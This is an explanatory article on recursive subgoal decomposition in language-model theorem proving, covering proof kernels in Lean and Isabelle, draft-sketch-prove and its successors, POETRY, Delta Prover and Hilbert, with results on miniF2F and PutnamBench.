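# Recursive subgoal decomposition in language-model theorem proving with formal checkers

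## What does a proof checker verify when a theorem is split into subgoals?

Recursive subgoal decomposition is a method of proving theorems by computer. When a language model cannot prove a theorem directly, it tries to prove smaller claims, called subgoals, that together imply the theorem. If it cannot prove a subgoal, it splits that subgoal again. A separate program, the proof checker, applies fixed logical rules to check every piece and accepts only valid proofs. Researchers developed the method from 2022 onwards, mostly on competition problems, and a machine-written formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in 2026.

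### Proof assistants

The proof checker is part of a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code and checking them mechanically. The most relevant proof assistants here are Lean and Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and the current generation, Lean 4, had its first full release in September 2023, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

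Proof assistants are large programs, and large programs have bugs, so their designers leave the final decision on whether a proof is valid to a small core called the kernel. The reference manual for Lean describes a kernel that "does nothing other than check proof terms", which are proofs written out in full in Lean's underlying logic. For long proofs, users instead write tactics, short commands such as `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, and `linarith`, which proves inequalities by adding up multiples of ones already available. Each tactic builds a proof term for the kernel to check. A buggy tactic can fail or build an invalid proof term, but the kernel rejects invalid terms. The kernel checks a language model's proofs in the same way, so an unreliable model can't get an invalid proof accepted either.

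This division of labour matters most when nobody can read the proof. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker on the proof and declared "full confidence". Kernels can also have bugs, so programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages to cross-check one another.

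Most proofs build on earlier results. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports that Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in September 2026. That is about 3,000 more theorems than the July figure that *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* took from the library's statistics page. The kernel has checked all of them, and a new proof can use any of them in a single line.

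The kernel checks the statement as written in code. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes this from the question of whether the code means what its author intended.

### How a language model uses one

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user states it and then enters tactics one after another, while Lean keeps a list of what remains to be proved. The proof is complete when the list is empty. A language model can also write the whole proof at once. In *PutnamBench*, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a few examples of simple Lean proofs and asked it to prove competition problems, with ten tries at each. One problem was to prove that for all integers a, b ≥ 2 there are positive integers x, y, z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. GPT-4 succeeded on the first try by supplying x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 and leaving the remaining arithmetic to the tactics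 `linarith` and `ring`.

It was also the only one of 640 Lean problems that GPT-4 solved. When code fails, Lean returns an error message, and later systems give that message to the model and ask for a corrected version. A typical failure is a reference to a Mathlib theorem that doesn't exist under that name. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) gives a model up to six rounds of such corrections on a short proof before it has to start afresh, and searches Mathlib again if the errors point to a missing or misnamed theorem.

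### One inequality, two subgoals

Take the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, used it to illustrate their method in Isabelle, and it is easy enough to do by hand. Move everything to one side and complete the square:

28a² − 10a + 1 = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28

A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 3/28, and the claim follows with a little to spare. Here is the skeleton of that argument in Lean:

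```lean
theorem example_ineq (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1
      = 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 + 3 / 28 := by
    sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 := by
    sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` states a subgoal. The keyword `sorry` is a temporary placeholder for a missing proof, as the Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* page explains. Lean issues a warning for it but still checks the rest of the file. A formal proof whose subgoals are stated but not proved is called a proof sketch.

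Lean can check the sketch before `h1` and `h2` are proved. In Lean's logic, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The sketch amounts to a function that takes proofs of `h1` and `h2` and returns a proof of the theorem. When Lean accepts the sketch, it has confirmed that this function has the correct type. This assembly check establishes that the subgoals, if true, imply the parent statement.

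The assembly check catches arguments that don't hang together. Suppose the model had offered 0 ≤ a² as its only subgoal. That is true, but no multiple of it yields the theorem, so `linarith` would fail and Lean would reject the sketch before the system spent any effort on proving the subgoal. (A logician may object that a true theorem follows from anything. What Lean checks is narrower, namely whether the closing step is a valid derivation from the subgoals as written.)

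Checking the sketch does not catch false subgoals. If 3/28 in `h1` were changed to 1/2, the sketch would still pass, because the theorem follows from the altered equation even though that equation is false.

That error appears later, when each subgoal must be proved. In the correct sketch, `ring` proves `h1`, and `positivity`, a tactic for showing that an expression is not negative, proves `h2`. Replacing the two `sorry`s with these tactics gives the kernel a complete proof to check. With 1/2 in place of 3/28, `ring` fails, as would any other tactic, because no proof exists.

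In practice, subgoals usually need proofs too long to fill in directly. Varambally and colleagues have a language model extract each `have` from the sketch, restate it as a separate theorem, and rewrite the sketch to call those theorems. Lean then checks the theorem statements and the rewritten sketch together, before any subgoal has a proof. The model can easily make a mistake when extracting a subgoal, because a claim that was true in the sketch may depend on something established a few lines earlier. If the sketch has already shown that a number is positive and the extracted theorem omits that fact, the theorem may be false.

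Proving subgoals as separate theorems also makes it easier to overlook a `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference warns that the editor can show check marks beside a theorem even when another theorem it relies on is still unproved. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof depends on, directly or indirectly. According to the reference's *Axioms* chapter, Lean implements `sorry` as a special axiom called `sorryAx`, so the list includes `sorryAx` if the theorem or anything it depends on uses `sorry`. Jiang and colleagues applied a similar rule in Isabelle, counting a proof only if Isabelle verified it and it contained neither `sorry` nor `oops`, another keyword that exits a proof without finishing it.

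### The tree

Completing the square is not the only way to prove the inequality. One can also notice that

28a² − 10a + 1 = (5a − 1)² + 3a²

which gives a sketch with three subgoals: the identity, and the fact that each of the two terms on the right is not negative. The sketch that Jiang and colleagues printed takes a longer route with five intermediate claims. Any one of these decompositions is enough. Within the one the system settles on, though, it has to prove every subgoal, and a sketch with a single `sorry` left in it proves nothing.

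Splitting goals repeatedly produces an AND-OR tree with the theorem at the top. Each goal branches into alternative decompositions, and each decomposition branches into its subgoals. A goal is solved if it has a direct proof, or if at least one of its decompositions passes the assembly check and all of that decomposition's subgoals are solved. A leaf is a subgoal that the system proves directly instead of splitting further, such as `h1` or `h2`.

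Recursion depth is how many times a subgoal may be split before the system gives up on that branch. Varambally and colleagues set the limit at five, counting the first split of the theorem. As is common in this field, their system divides the work between two models. A prover model, trained to write formal proofs, attempts the theorem and the subgoals. A general-purpose language model, the reasoner, plans in ordinary language and writes the sketches.

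The prover model makes four attempts at each subgoal. If all four fail, the reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true and properly stated, and if it decides otherwise, the system redoes the sketch. No kernel checks this judgment, which may well be wrong. The system may discard a usable sketch because the reasoner rejected a true subgoal, or waste attempts on a false one that the reasoner approved. Both mistakes lose time, but neither lets a false claim into the finished proof.

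### Counting successes

Since the checker recognizes a valid proof, a system can try as often as its budget allows and keep whichever attempt passes. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems solved when k attempts are allowed and one valid proof suffices. If a single attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

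1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which climbs quickly. At p = 1% it reaches 63% after a hundred attempts.

Actual success rates rise much more slowly with repeated attempts. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) tested an early prover model, which solved 24.6% of their Lean test problems at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8. If every problem had the same 24.6% chance of being solved, eight attempts would have solved about 90% of them. Evidently, the model could solve some problems nearly every time but had almost no chance on most of the others, where seven more attempts hardly help. Splitting a problem is one way to replace an attempt that has almost no chance with several that each have a reasonable one.

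The amount of work in an "attempt" varies by method. An attempt can be one piece of text from the model or, as Tsoukalas and colleagues point out, an entire search that may query the model many times. Two pass@k figures with the same k can therefore represent very different amounts of computation. The measure also fits systems that decompose problems poorly, because they use more computation on hard problems than on easy ones.

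Most reported results in this field come from two benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues introduced the older one, miniF2F, in 2021. It has 488 formalized problems, 244 for testing and 244 for validation, ranging from school exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Of these, 260 come from MATH, an existing collection of graded exercises. An instruction such as "find all numbers such that…" is not a theorem, so the formal version includes the answer and asks only for a proof that it is correct, which Zheng and colleagues concede is sometimes much easier.

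PutnamBench draws on the Putnam, the North American competition for undergraduates, and requires much more mathematics. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, which Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote separately from the theorem statement so that a tester can either supply it or make the system find it. The benchmark was released with 640 problems and has since grown. The Lean part had 644 and later 658, according to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025), and 660 by the time of *Ax-Prover* (2025), so percentages from different papers may use slightly different totals.

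Scores have risen far more than the number of problems. In 2024, the best method that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried, draft-sketch-prove in Isabelle, solved 4 of the 640 problems. About a year later, Varambally and colleagues solved 462 of 660 in Lean. *Ax-Prover* described miniF2F as saturated in October 2025.

### Why the method is of interest beyond mathematics

When a proof is split into a tree of subgoals, no step counts until the kernel has accepted it. This check addresses a standard worry about giving a language model long tasks, which is that long chains of fallible steps usually fail, because one bad step can spoil everything that rests on it and each added step makes a bad one more likely. Without the check, a proof with thousands of subgoals would be especially vulnerable. Does checking every step break the connection between length and failure, or can errors still enter through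 something the kernel doesn't check? If it does break the connection, does that tell us anything about tasks with no kernel, such as writing a policy or answering a hard question through a tree of delegated subquestions, as in Paul Christiano's thought experiment HCH?

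## How did draft-sketch-prove turn informal proofs into checkable pieces?

Isabelle users were splitting theorems into subgoals by hand long before language models could. Lawrence Paulson's *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2010) describes how a user writes a proof sketch and then replaces each `sorry` placeholder with a proof, using Sledgehammer to search automatically for a proof of each goal. A Cambridge course taught this method in 2010, and students were allowed to hand in work largely generated by Sledgehammer.

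The user still had to decide which claims to state. In October 2022, Jiang and colleagues gave that job to a language model, in a method they called draft-sketch-prove (DSP).

### Sledgehammer as a gap filler

Sledgehammer first chooses library theorems that might help. It scores each theorem by the symbols it shares with the goal, giving rare symbols more weight, and keeps a few hundred. It then translates the goal and those theorems into a simpler logic and runs several external provers. When one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer keeps only the list of theorems used in it. A prover inside Isabelle, often Metis, searches for its own proof from that short list, and Isabelle's kernel checks it. For the claim that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2, Sledgehammer returns a single line citing the facts that divisibility is transitive and that 4 is even.

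Sledgehammer discards the external provers' finished proofs because they aren't reliable. The translation leaves out most type information, which would overwhelm the provers. Without that information, some false statements become provable. Paulson recounts that Josef Urban ran MaLARea, a system that learns from earlier proofs, on Sledgehammer's test problems. It solved all of them easily because it had found a contradiction in the translated library and reused it each time. Isabelle would reject such a proof at the last step.

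Sledgehammer does best on small steps. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) reports that it proved 48% of 1,240 goals from existing Isabelle theories. It does far worse on whole competition problems, proving 10.4% of the miniF2F test set in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. According to *HybridProver* (2025), it also handles induction poorly, but finds proofs more easily when the user supplies subgoals. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that, in proofs about software, Sledgehammer fails on many original goals but can often finish once a search has reduced them to something simpler.

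### From draft to proof

A DSP attempt begins with an informal proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which either a human or a language model writes. Nothing checks it.

Next, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex turns the draft into an Isabelle sketch. Jiang and colleagues wrote 20 examples by hand, each pairing an informal proof with a sketch, and included three of them in the prompt for every new problem. Each example sketch quotes the informal proof in comments, with each passage just above the code that formalizes it, and Codex copies this layout. Isabelle suits this because its users already write proofs as a sequence of stated claims, much as textbooks do.

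An automated prover then tries to close each gap with 11 common tactics, with a ten-second limit. If none works, it calls Sledgehammer for up to two minutes. If the prover closes every gap, Isabelle checks the completed proof; otherwise, the attempt fails.

### Why a wrong draft can still work

Isabelle ignores comments, so an error in the draft does harm only if it leads to a bad sketch. Jiang and colleagues read 50 machine-written drafts that had led to valid formal proofs. Of these, 29 were entirely correct, 16 contained a clearly wrong step, and 5 were nonsense that merely rephrased the conclusion. For 13 of the 21 flawed drafts, the sketch made little use of the draft and the automated prover found the proof by itself. In the other eight cases, Codex repaired the argument by skipping the wrong step or stating a correct version of it.

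One of the flawed drafts was for Bernoulli's inequality, 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ for x > −1. It claimed that (1 + nx)ⁿ ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ, which is false at n = 2 and x = 1, where it would mean 9 ≤ 4. The sketch kept little more than the idea of induction on n, and started the induction at 0 instead of 1. The automated prover proved the induction step by finding Bernoulli's inequality in Isabelle's library.

This is limited evidence, because all 50 drafts came from successful attempts and the automated prover could solve 23 of the problems without a sketch. Of the drafts for the other 27 problems, which did need a sketch, 21 were completely correct and six had small errors.

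A correct draft can also be useless. The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The human-written proof uses (a, b) to mean the greatest common divisor of a and b:

(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 1) = 1

In Isabelle (a, b) is an ordered pair. Codex copied the notation into a sketch, whose first claim was therefore that two different pairs are equal, and no prover can close that gap. Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, wrote the divisions out instead:

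21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + 7n + 1

14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1

Codex turned these into claims that a standard tactic proves at once, and DSP solved the problem.

### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues tested DSP on all of miniF2F, with 100 sketches per problem. Codex wrote these sketches either from a single human-written draft or from 100 model-written drafts, one sketch per draft. The table gives the share of problems solved, with Minerva's size in billions of parameters.

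| Method | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Sledgehammer and 11 tactics | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| DSP, human drafts | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| DSP, Codex drafts | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| DSP, Minerva 8B drafts | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| DSP, Minerva 62B drafts | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| DSP, Minerva 540B drafts | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| Human drafts, no comments in sketches | 37.7% | 36.5% |
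| No drafts | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Human drafts, complete proofs instead of sketches | 32.8% | 30.3% |

With sketches, the automated prover solved nearly twice as many test problems as it did alone. The best earlier Isabelle result in the comparison was 35.2%, from a further-trained version of *Thor* (2022), which searches for proofs step by step using a language model and Sledgehammer.

Human drafts had almost no advantage, leading to 200 solved problems across both sets, against 199 for drafts from either of the larger Minerva models. The 540B model is better at mathematics than the 62B model, yet its drafts led to no more solved problems. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the bottleneck had moved from drafting to sketching and proving. With 200 sketches per problem, drafts from the 540B model led to 209 solved problems, against 203 for human drafts. Variety seems to explain this, since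 for a fixed number of sketches, the method solved the most problems when it spread the sketches over as many drafts as possible.

For the last row of the table, Codex wrote complete proofs without an automated prover. This lowered the share of test problems solved by nine percentage points, the largest drop of the three ablations (experiments that remove one component). Codex solved 154 problems this way with 100 attempts at each, while DSP with human drafts solved as many after seven attempts at each.

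These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of splitting. Codex and the automated prover have different strengths, so trying both on each whole theorem would beat using either alone. The 1959 olympiad problem is better evidence because its proof probably required both. The key step cites about ten library facts that Codex did not supply, and the automated prover could hardly have reached that step without the divisions stated before it.

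### The same stages with stronger parts

DSP did not transfer easily to Lean. Two later Lean re-implementations solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, even though they used newer language models. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, by Chenrui Cao and colleagues, attributes the drop to Aesop, Lean's general-purpose proof search, which is weaker than Sledgehammer. By then, prover models trained at large scale also performed much better than DSP.

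In June 2025, Cao and colleagues revived the method as DSP+, which works in Lean, keeps the three stages and trains no new model. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, writes the draft. DSP+ discards the reasoning and keeps a short list of steps, each a single equation.

DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, writes the sketch. Beside each subgoal it lists the earlier facts that the proof is likely to need, because irrelevant facts make the search worse. These lists are sometimes wrong, so DSP+ runs part of its search with only the listed facts and the rest with all available facts. Sketches also often contain lines that Lean rejects. To keep the rest of the sketch, DSP+ deletes malformed subgoals along with the lines that depend on them, and replaces faulty proof lines with `sorry`.

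DSP+ fills the gaps by adding BFS-Prover, a small prover model that proposes one tactic at a time, to Aesop's search. With 128 attempts per problem, the system solved 74.2% of the miniF2F test set and 24 of 644 PutnamBench problems. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 79.5% of miniF2F, or 80.7% when the stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts. Kimina-Prover-Preview, a specially trained prover model ten times the size of BFS-Prover, needed 8,192 attempts to reach its best score, also 80.7%. Pooling the results of six combinations of models raised DSP+'s score to 83.6%.

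Most of the evidence suggests that gap filling was the old bottleneck. When Cao and colleagues removed BFS-Prover and left the gaps to standard tactics, the score at 128 attempts fell from 74.2% to 47.5%. Skipping the draft lowered the score comparatively little, since DeepSeek-V3 could sketch directly from the theorem, and supplying human proofs brought no overall improvement. The sketch stage mattered more than the draft. Accuracy dropped significantly when either the lists of relevant facts or the repair of faulty lines was removed. These results fit the suspicion from 2022 that sketching and proving were the weak stages.

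Much of the final 79.5% score is also due to the gap filler, BFS-Prover, which had already solved 70.8% of the same test set without drafts or sketches. The 8.7-point difference is only a rough measure of what drafting and sketching added, because the search budgets differ.

### One hard subgoal defeats the attempt

A bad draft does more damage on difficult problems than the Bernoulli example suggests. A 1977 olympiad problem concerns a function f from the positive integers to themselves that satisfies f(n + 1) > f(f(n)) for every n, and asks for a proof that f(n) = n. The draft in DSP+ began with f(1) = 1 and gave no argument for it. The claim is true, but proving it takes most of the work of the whole problem. Later the draft went from n + 1 + k ≥ n + 2 to f(n + 1 + k) ≥ f(n + 2), which assumes without proof that f never decreases. The later stages translate and execute the draft as written,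 so the prover had to fill gaps about as hard as the theorem.

Other gaps look trivial but are still hard for provers to fill. Cao and colleagues give the example of the claim that 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 are the only positive divisors of 81. In another case, BFS-Prover failed to show that b⁹ = (2/3)⁹ implies b = 2/3 for a real number b, although a different prover model proved it with a moderate search. A person stuck on the divisors of 81 would split the claim into steps, first noting that a divisor can't exceed 81 and then checking the candidates.

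Neither DSP nor DSP+ can respond to a failed gap like that. A sketch may nest claims inside other claims, as the one for 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 does, but the language model writes the whole sketch before the prover tries any of the gaps. If a gap stays open, the system can only make another attempt, which may not avoid it.

Varambally and colleagues make this criticism of DSP, DSP+ and LEGO-Prover, a descendant of DSP that saves proved lemmas for later use. Their own system splits subgoals further when it fails to prove them. The manual routine that DSP automated also allowed further splitting. According to Paulson, a user who could not replace a `sorry` with Sledgehammer or another automated method could replace it with "a nested proof development of the same form".

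## How do provers split a subgoal again, and how deep do they need to go?

POETRY, which Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proving Theorems Recursively*, automates the nested routine that Paulson describes. It writes Isabelle proofs one level at a time. At each level it looks for a sketch that Isabelle accepts, with `sorry` in place of every deeper proof. It starts on the gaps only after finding such a sketch, and each gap may get a sketch of its own.

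### One level at a time

Many provers of the time built proofs step by step. A language model proposes several next steps, Isabelle runs them, and the search continues from the highest-scoring resulting state. The score is often the probability that the model assigns to the steps so far, which is a poor guide to whether they will lead to a proof. The search can introduce an intermediate claim that the theorem doesn't need and then spend all its time proving it.

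To avoid this, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on human-written Isabelle proofs split into levels. Isabelle reports how deeply each line of a proof is nested, so a program can keep the lines at one level and replace every deeper block with `sorry`. They attached each `sorry` to the claim before it so that the model learned to write both as a single step. Otherwise, the model might have started proving the claim instead of writing `sorry`.

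When POETRY finds a complete sketch, it pauses the search at that level and starts searching for a proof of a skipped claim. If the new search fails, POETRY returns to the paused one and looks for a different sketch. This lets it recover from a sketch that rests on a false claim, such as one that derives a + b = b + a from a = b. POETRY allows ten levels, two minutes for each search below the first level, and ten minutes for the whole theorem.

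Splitting a proof into sketches can greatly reduce the number of possible step sequences. POETRY considers 32 candidates for each step, so a proof of 12 consecutive steps is one of 32¹², or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences. If the same proof consists of four sketches of three steps each, and the search can settle each sketch separately, there are only 4 × 32³, or about 131,000. Real searches try a tiny fraction of either number, because the model ranks the candidates. Sketches with false claims also reduce the saving, since each one leads to a failed search at the next level. Wang and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that their method avoids exponential growth.

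With one attempt per problem, POETRY solved 42.2% of both the validation and test halves of miniF2F. A model that searched step by step, trained on the same proofs without the added `sorry`s, solved 39.3% and 37.3% respectively, so recursion gained 3.9 points on average. The 5.1-point margin in the paper's abstract is over the best earlier search-based system.

The gain was only 0.7 points on PISA, a test set of 2,236 theorems from Isabelle's libraries. About two-thirds of these theorems have single-level human proofs, where POETRY has nothing to defer, and on those it did as well as the step-by-step version. POETRY solved 13.6% of the rest, and the step-by-step version solved 11.1%. POETRY proved 99 theorems that the step-by-step version missed but, judging by the totals, also missed about 80 that the other proved.

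The longest proof grew from 10 steps to 26 on PISA, and from 3 to 18 on miniF2F. Average lengths rose much less, from 1.62 steps to 2.09 on PISA. Length also makes a recursive system look better than it is, because nesting adds lines without necessarily adding mathematics. One miniF2F proof in Wang and colleagues' paper opens a nested block, defines an abbreviation it never uses, and then restates the goal.

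A theorem about polynomials is better evidence. POETRY proved it in 71 seconds, with an 11-step proof split into three sketches of at most four steps each. The step-by-step search found the same first two steps but never continued from them, and it reached its ten-minute limit while exploring other paths.

### Eighty-three subgoals on one level

A prover can also respond to a failed subgoal by rewriting the sketch that contains it. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, July 2025) describes Delta Prover, which does this in Lean using the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro with no further training.

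They needed to store the subproblems of a sketch, extract each one as a theorem, and put the finished proofs back. They found no convenient way to do all three in Lean, so they built a small language on top of it with four commands. `suppose` introduces an assumption. `define` introduces an object, such as a function or a finite set, and infers its type. `show … by` states a subproblem and records its proof if there is one. `conclude` uses the records to write an ordinary Lean proof of the whole theorem, which the kernel can check. Gemini had presumably never seen this language, so the prompt includes examples of how to use it.

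Delta Prover first tries to prove the theorem directly. Gemini corrects its failed proofs using Lean's error messages and Mathlib search results. In one case, Gemini had given a theorem name ending in `Icc` when the real name ends in `Ico`. With a limit of 1,024 calls per problem, Zhou and colleagues found that repeatedly correcting one proof generally worked better than repeatedly starting over.

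If direct proof fails, Gemini writes a proof in prose and turns it into a sketch, and Delta Prover runs the same correction loop on each subproblem. If any remain unsolved, Delta Prover gives Gemini a list of them and asks for a better sketch, a step Zhou and colleagues call reflection. Delta Prover never splits an individual subproblem, so any finer steps have to appear in the new sketch. In the published pseudocode, it attempts all of the new sketch's subproblems from scratch.

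Their showpiece is the first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all integers a and b. Correcting whole proofs got nowhere in 1,024 calls. With decomposition, Gemini's first round produced 83 subproblems, which took about four calls each, or some 330 in total.

Many of the 83 subproblems are single lines of algebra. With c = f(0), setting a = 0 gives c + 2f(b) = f(f(b)), and setting b = 0 gives f(2a) + 2c = f(f(a)). Together these give f(2a) = 2f(a) − c. Setting b = 1 in the original equation then gives f(a + 1) = f(a) + f(1) − c, so f changes by the same amount at every step and its graph is a straight line. The sketch lists each of these equations as a separate subproblem, and often the unsimplified version as another.

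Delta Prover solved 95.9% of the miniF2F test set, using at most 16,384 calls on any problem it solved. Gemini alone solved 49.1% with 16,384 independent attempts. Correction, retrieval and splitting all contribute to the difference, but Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of splitting separately only on the 2019 problem.

With a single wide sketch, the model has to guess how small the steps need to be before the system has tried to prove any of them, and one bad guess means writing another sketch. A recursive system can start with large steps and split only those it fails to prove.

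### Hilbert's algorithm

Hilbert both revises bad sketches and splits hard subgoals. Varambally and colleagues released it in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It works as follows:

1. The prover model writes four proofs of the theorem. If Lean accepts one, Hilbert stops.
2. Otherwise, the reasoner writes up to five search queries in plain language. For each query, a search program returns the five Mathlib entries whose descriptions are closest in meaning, and the reasoner keeps those that look relevant.
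3. With these theorems at hand, the reasoner writes a detailed informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch. Lean checks the sketch, and the reasoner corrects any errors. Hilbert allows four sketches per theorem.
4. The reasoner restates every `have` in the sketch as a separate theorem. Hilbert counts these theorems to make sure that none is missing, and Lean checks that each is well formed.
5. The reasoner rewrites the sketch so that it calls these theorems, and Lean runs the assembly check.
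6. The prover model writes four proofs of each subgoal.
7. For each subgoal that is still unproved, the reasoner judges whether it is true and properly stated. If one isn't, the reasoner revises the sketch, and Hilbert extracts and checks the subgoals again.
8. If a subgoal passes this review, the reasoner retrieves theorems for it and tries to write a short proof, correcting it up to six times. Hilbert abandons a proof that is still wrong and longer than 30 lines. It repeats this whole step up to six times.
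9. If the subgoal remains unproved, Hilbert applies steps 2 to 8 to it as though it were the original theorem, down to a depth of five.
10. Once every subgoal has a proof, Hilbert joins these proofs to the rewritten sketch. If any subgoal stays open, it starts the decomposition again with another sketch.

Hilbert runs the prover first because it is cheaper to run than the reasoner, and a valid proof also settles whether the subgoal is true. Hilbert uses the reasoner to judge the subgoal only when the prover has failed. The 30-line limit is also meant to keep costs down, since a long failed proof suggests that the subgoal needs splitting.

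The reasoner's review in step 7 often finds a missing hypothesis. It also catches errors caused by Lean's natural-number arithmetic, where 2 − 3 and 1/3 both equal 0, so a subgoal that looks like ordinary algebra can be false. The prompts for writing sketches and extracting subgoals include long warnings about this.

One problem from a 2002 American school competition needed only one split. The task is to prove that if 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number for a positive integer n, then n = 42. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 671 billion parameters, had failed on it in more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert's sketch rewrites the sum as (41n + 42)/(42n). Its next claims are that 42n divides 41n + 42 and that the quotient must be 1. This gives 42n = 41n + 42, so n = 42.

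Most of the finished proof deals with the divisibility claim, which a person would cover in one line. The formal theorem expresses "is a whole number" as "has denominator 1", and the proof needs dozens of lines to get from there to divisibility.

### Why recursion needs a limit

The assembly check does not test whether a subgoal is easier than the theorem it came from. Hilbert prompts the reasoner to make subgoals simpler, but Lean would accept a sketch whose only subgoal was the theorem itself, so without a limit, a system could keep splitting forever.

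*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) includes a sketch that comes close to this, written by GPT-5 for the theorem that for every number n there is a prime greater than n. Two of its five subgoals merely claim that the product of all primes up to n exists. The next two contain the argument that this product plus one has a prime divisor and that any such divisor is greater than n. The fifth repeats the theorem word for word. It is easy to prove if the system passes on the earlier claims as hypotheses, but otherwise it is as hard as the original theorem.

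Gödel's Poetry is an open-source system that applies POETRY's recursion in Lean. By default, Goedel-Prover-V2 attempts direct proofs and GPT-5 writes the sketches, but users can swap in other models. Like Hilbert, the system searches Mathlib before sketching. A program then extracts the subgoals from the syntax tree that Lean builds from the sketch. Hilbert instead has its reasoner extract them, because Varambally and colleagues found this more reliable than parsing the code.

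By default, Gödel's Poetry allows 20 levels of decomposition. When a branch goes deeper than that, the system returns to an ancestor at least two levels up and splits it differently. The published score of 90.4% on miniF2F is for the prover model without decomposition. Davis writes that decomposition improves significantly on this score, but had not yet fully benchmarked the improvement. The system therefore provides no evidence so far that 20 levels are better than five.

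### What Hilbert solved, and at what cost

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on the miniF2F test set with two prover models and three reasoners: Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b. They did not report results for gpt-oss-120b with the smaller prover.

| Prover model | Alone, 4 attempts | Alone, 8,192 attempts | Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b | Hilbert with Flash | Hilbert with Pro |
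|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 74.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 61.3% | 75.0% | – | 96.7% | 98.4% |

The best combination failed on two of the 244 problems. Varambally and colleagues report gains of up to 37 points over the provers' scores with four attempts, but the gains with Gemini 2.5 Pro over the provers' scores with 8,192 attempts are 7 points for the stronger prover and 23 for the weaker one. With gpt-oss-120b as the reasoner, Hilbert scored slightly lower than the stronger prover did with thousands of attempts, although Hilbert used far fewer calls.

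With Pro as the reasoner, replacing the weaker prover with the stronger one added less than a point. Replacing Flash with Pro added 1.7 points with the weaker prover and 4.5 with the stronger one. The gap between reasoners is far wider on PutnamBench. A good sketch seems to leave subgoals that even a modest prover can handle, at least on problems of this difficulty.

Removing the Mathlib search lowered the score by 1.3 points, or about three problems, with either prover. The effect on computation was larger, at least with Goedel-Prover-V2. On problems that needed decomposition, reasoner calls rose from an average of 548 to 862, and the reasoner processed 4.0 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 2.3 million. With the DeepSeek prover, reasoner calls hardly changed, but prover calls rose from 205 to 290. Without retrieval, the models more often cite theorems under the wrong names or miss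 ones that would shorten the proof.

With the best combination, Hilbert's successful miniF2F proofs averaged 231 model calls and 0.9 million tokens. The hardest problems needed up to 11,300 calls and 22.8 million tokens. That is far more text than the models can take in at once, and Hilbert can use so many tokens only because each call handles a small part of the proof.

Hilbert's proofs average 247 lines, compared with 87 for the large DeepSeek prover, and the longest has 8,313. Hilbert's average is higher partly because it solved more of the harder problems.

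Hilbert solved 55.9% of PutnamBench with one attempt per problem, and 70.0% when Varambally and colleagues allowed repeated attempts. In the single-attempt run, half of the successful proofs took 817 model calls or fewer, but the average was 5,352 because a few took far more.

### Two levels were nearly enough

Varambally and colleagues also varied the depth limit on miniF2F, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover. The last column shows their percentages converted to numbers of problems.

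| Depth limit | Solved | Problems out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prover alone, 4 attempts) | about 75% | about 183 |
| 2 | 98.36% | 240 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 241 |
| 5 (main result) | 99.2% | 242 |
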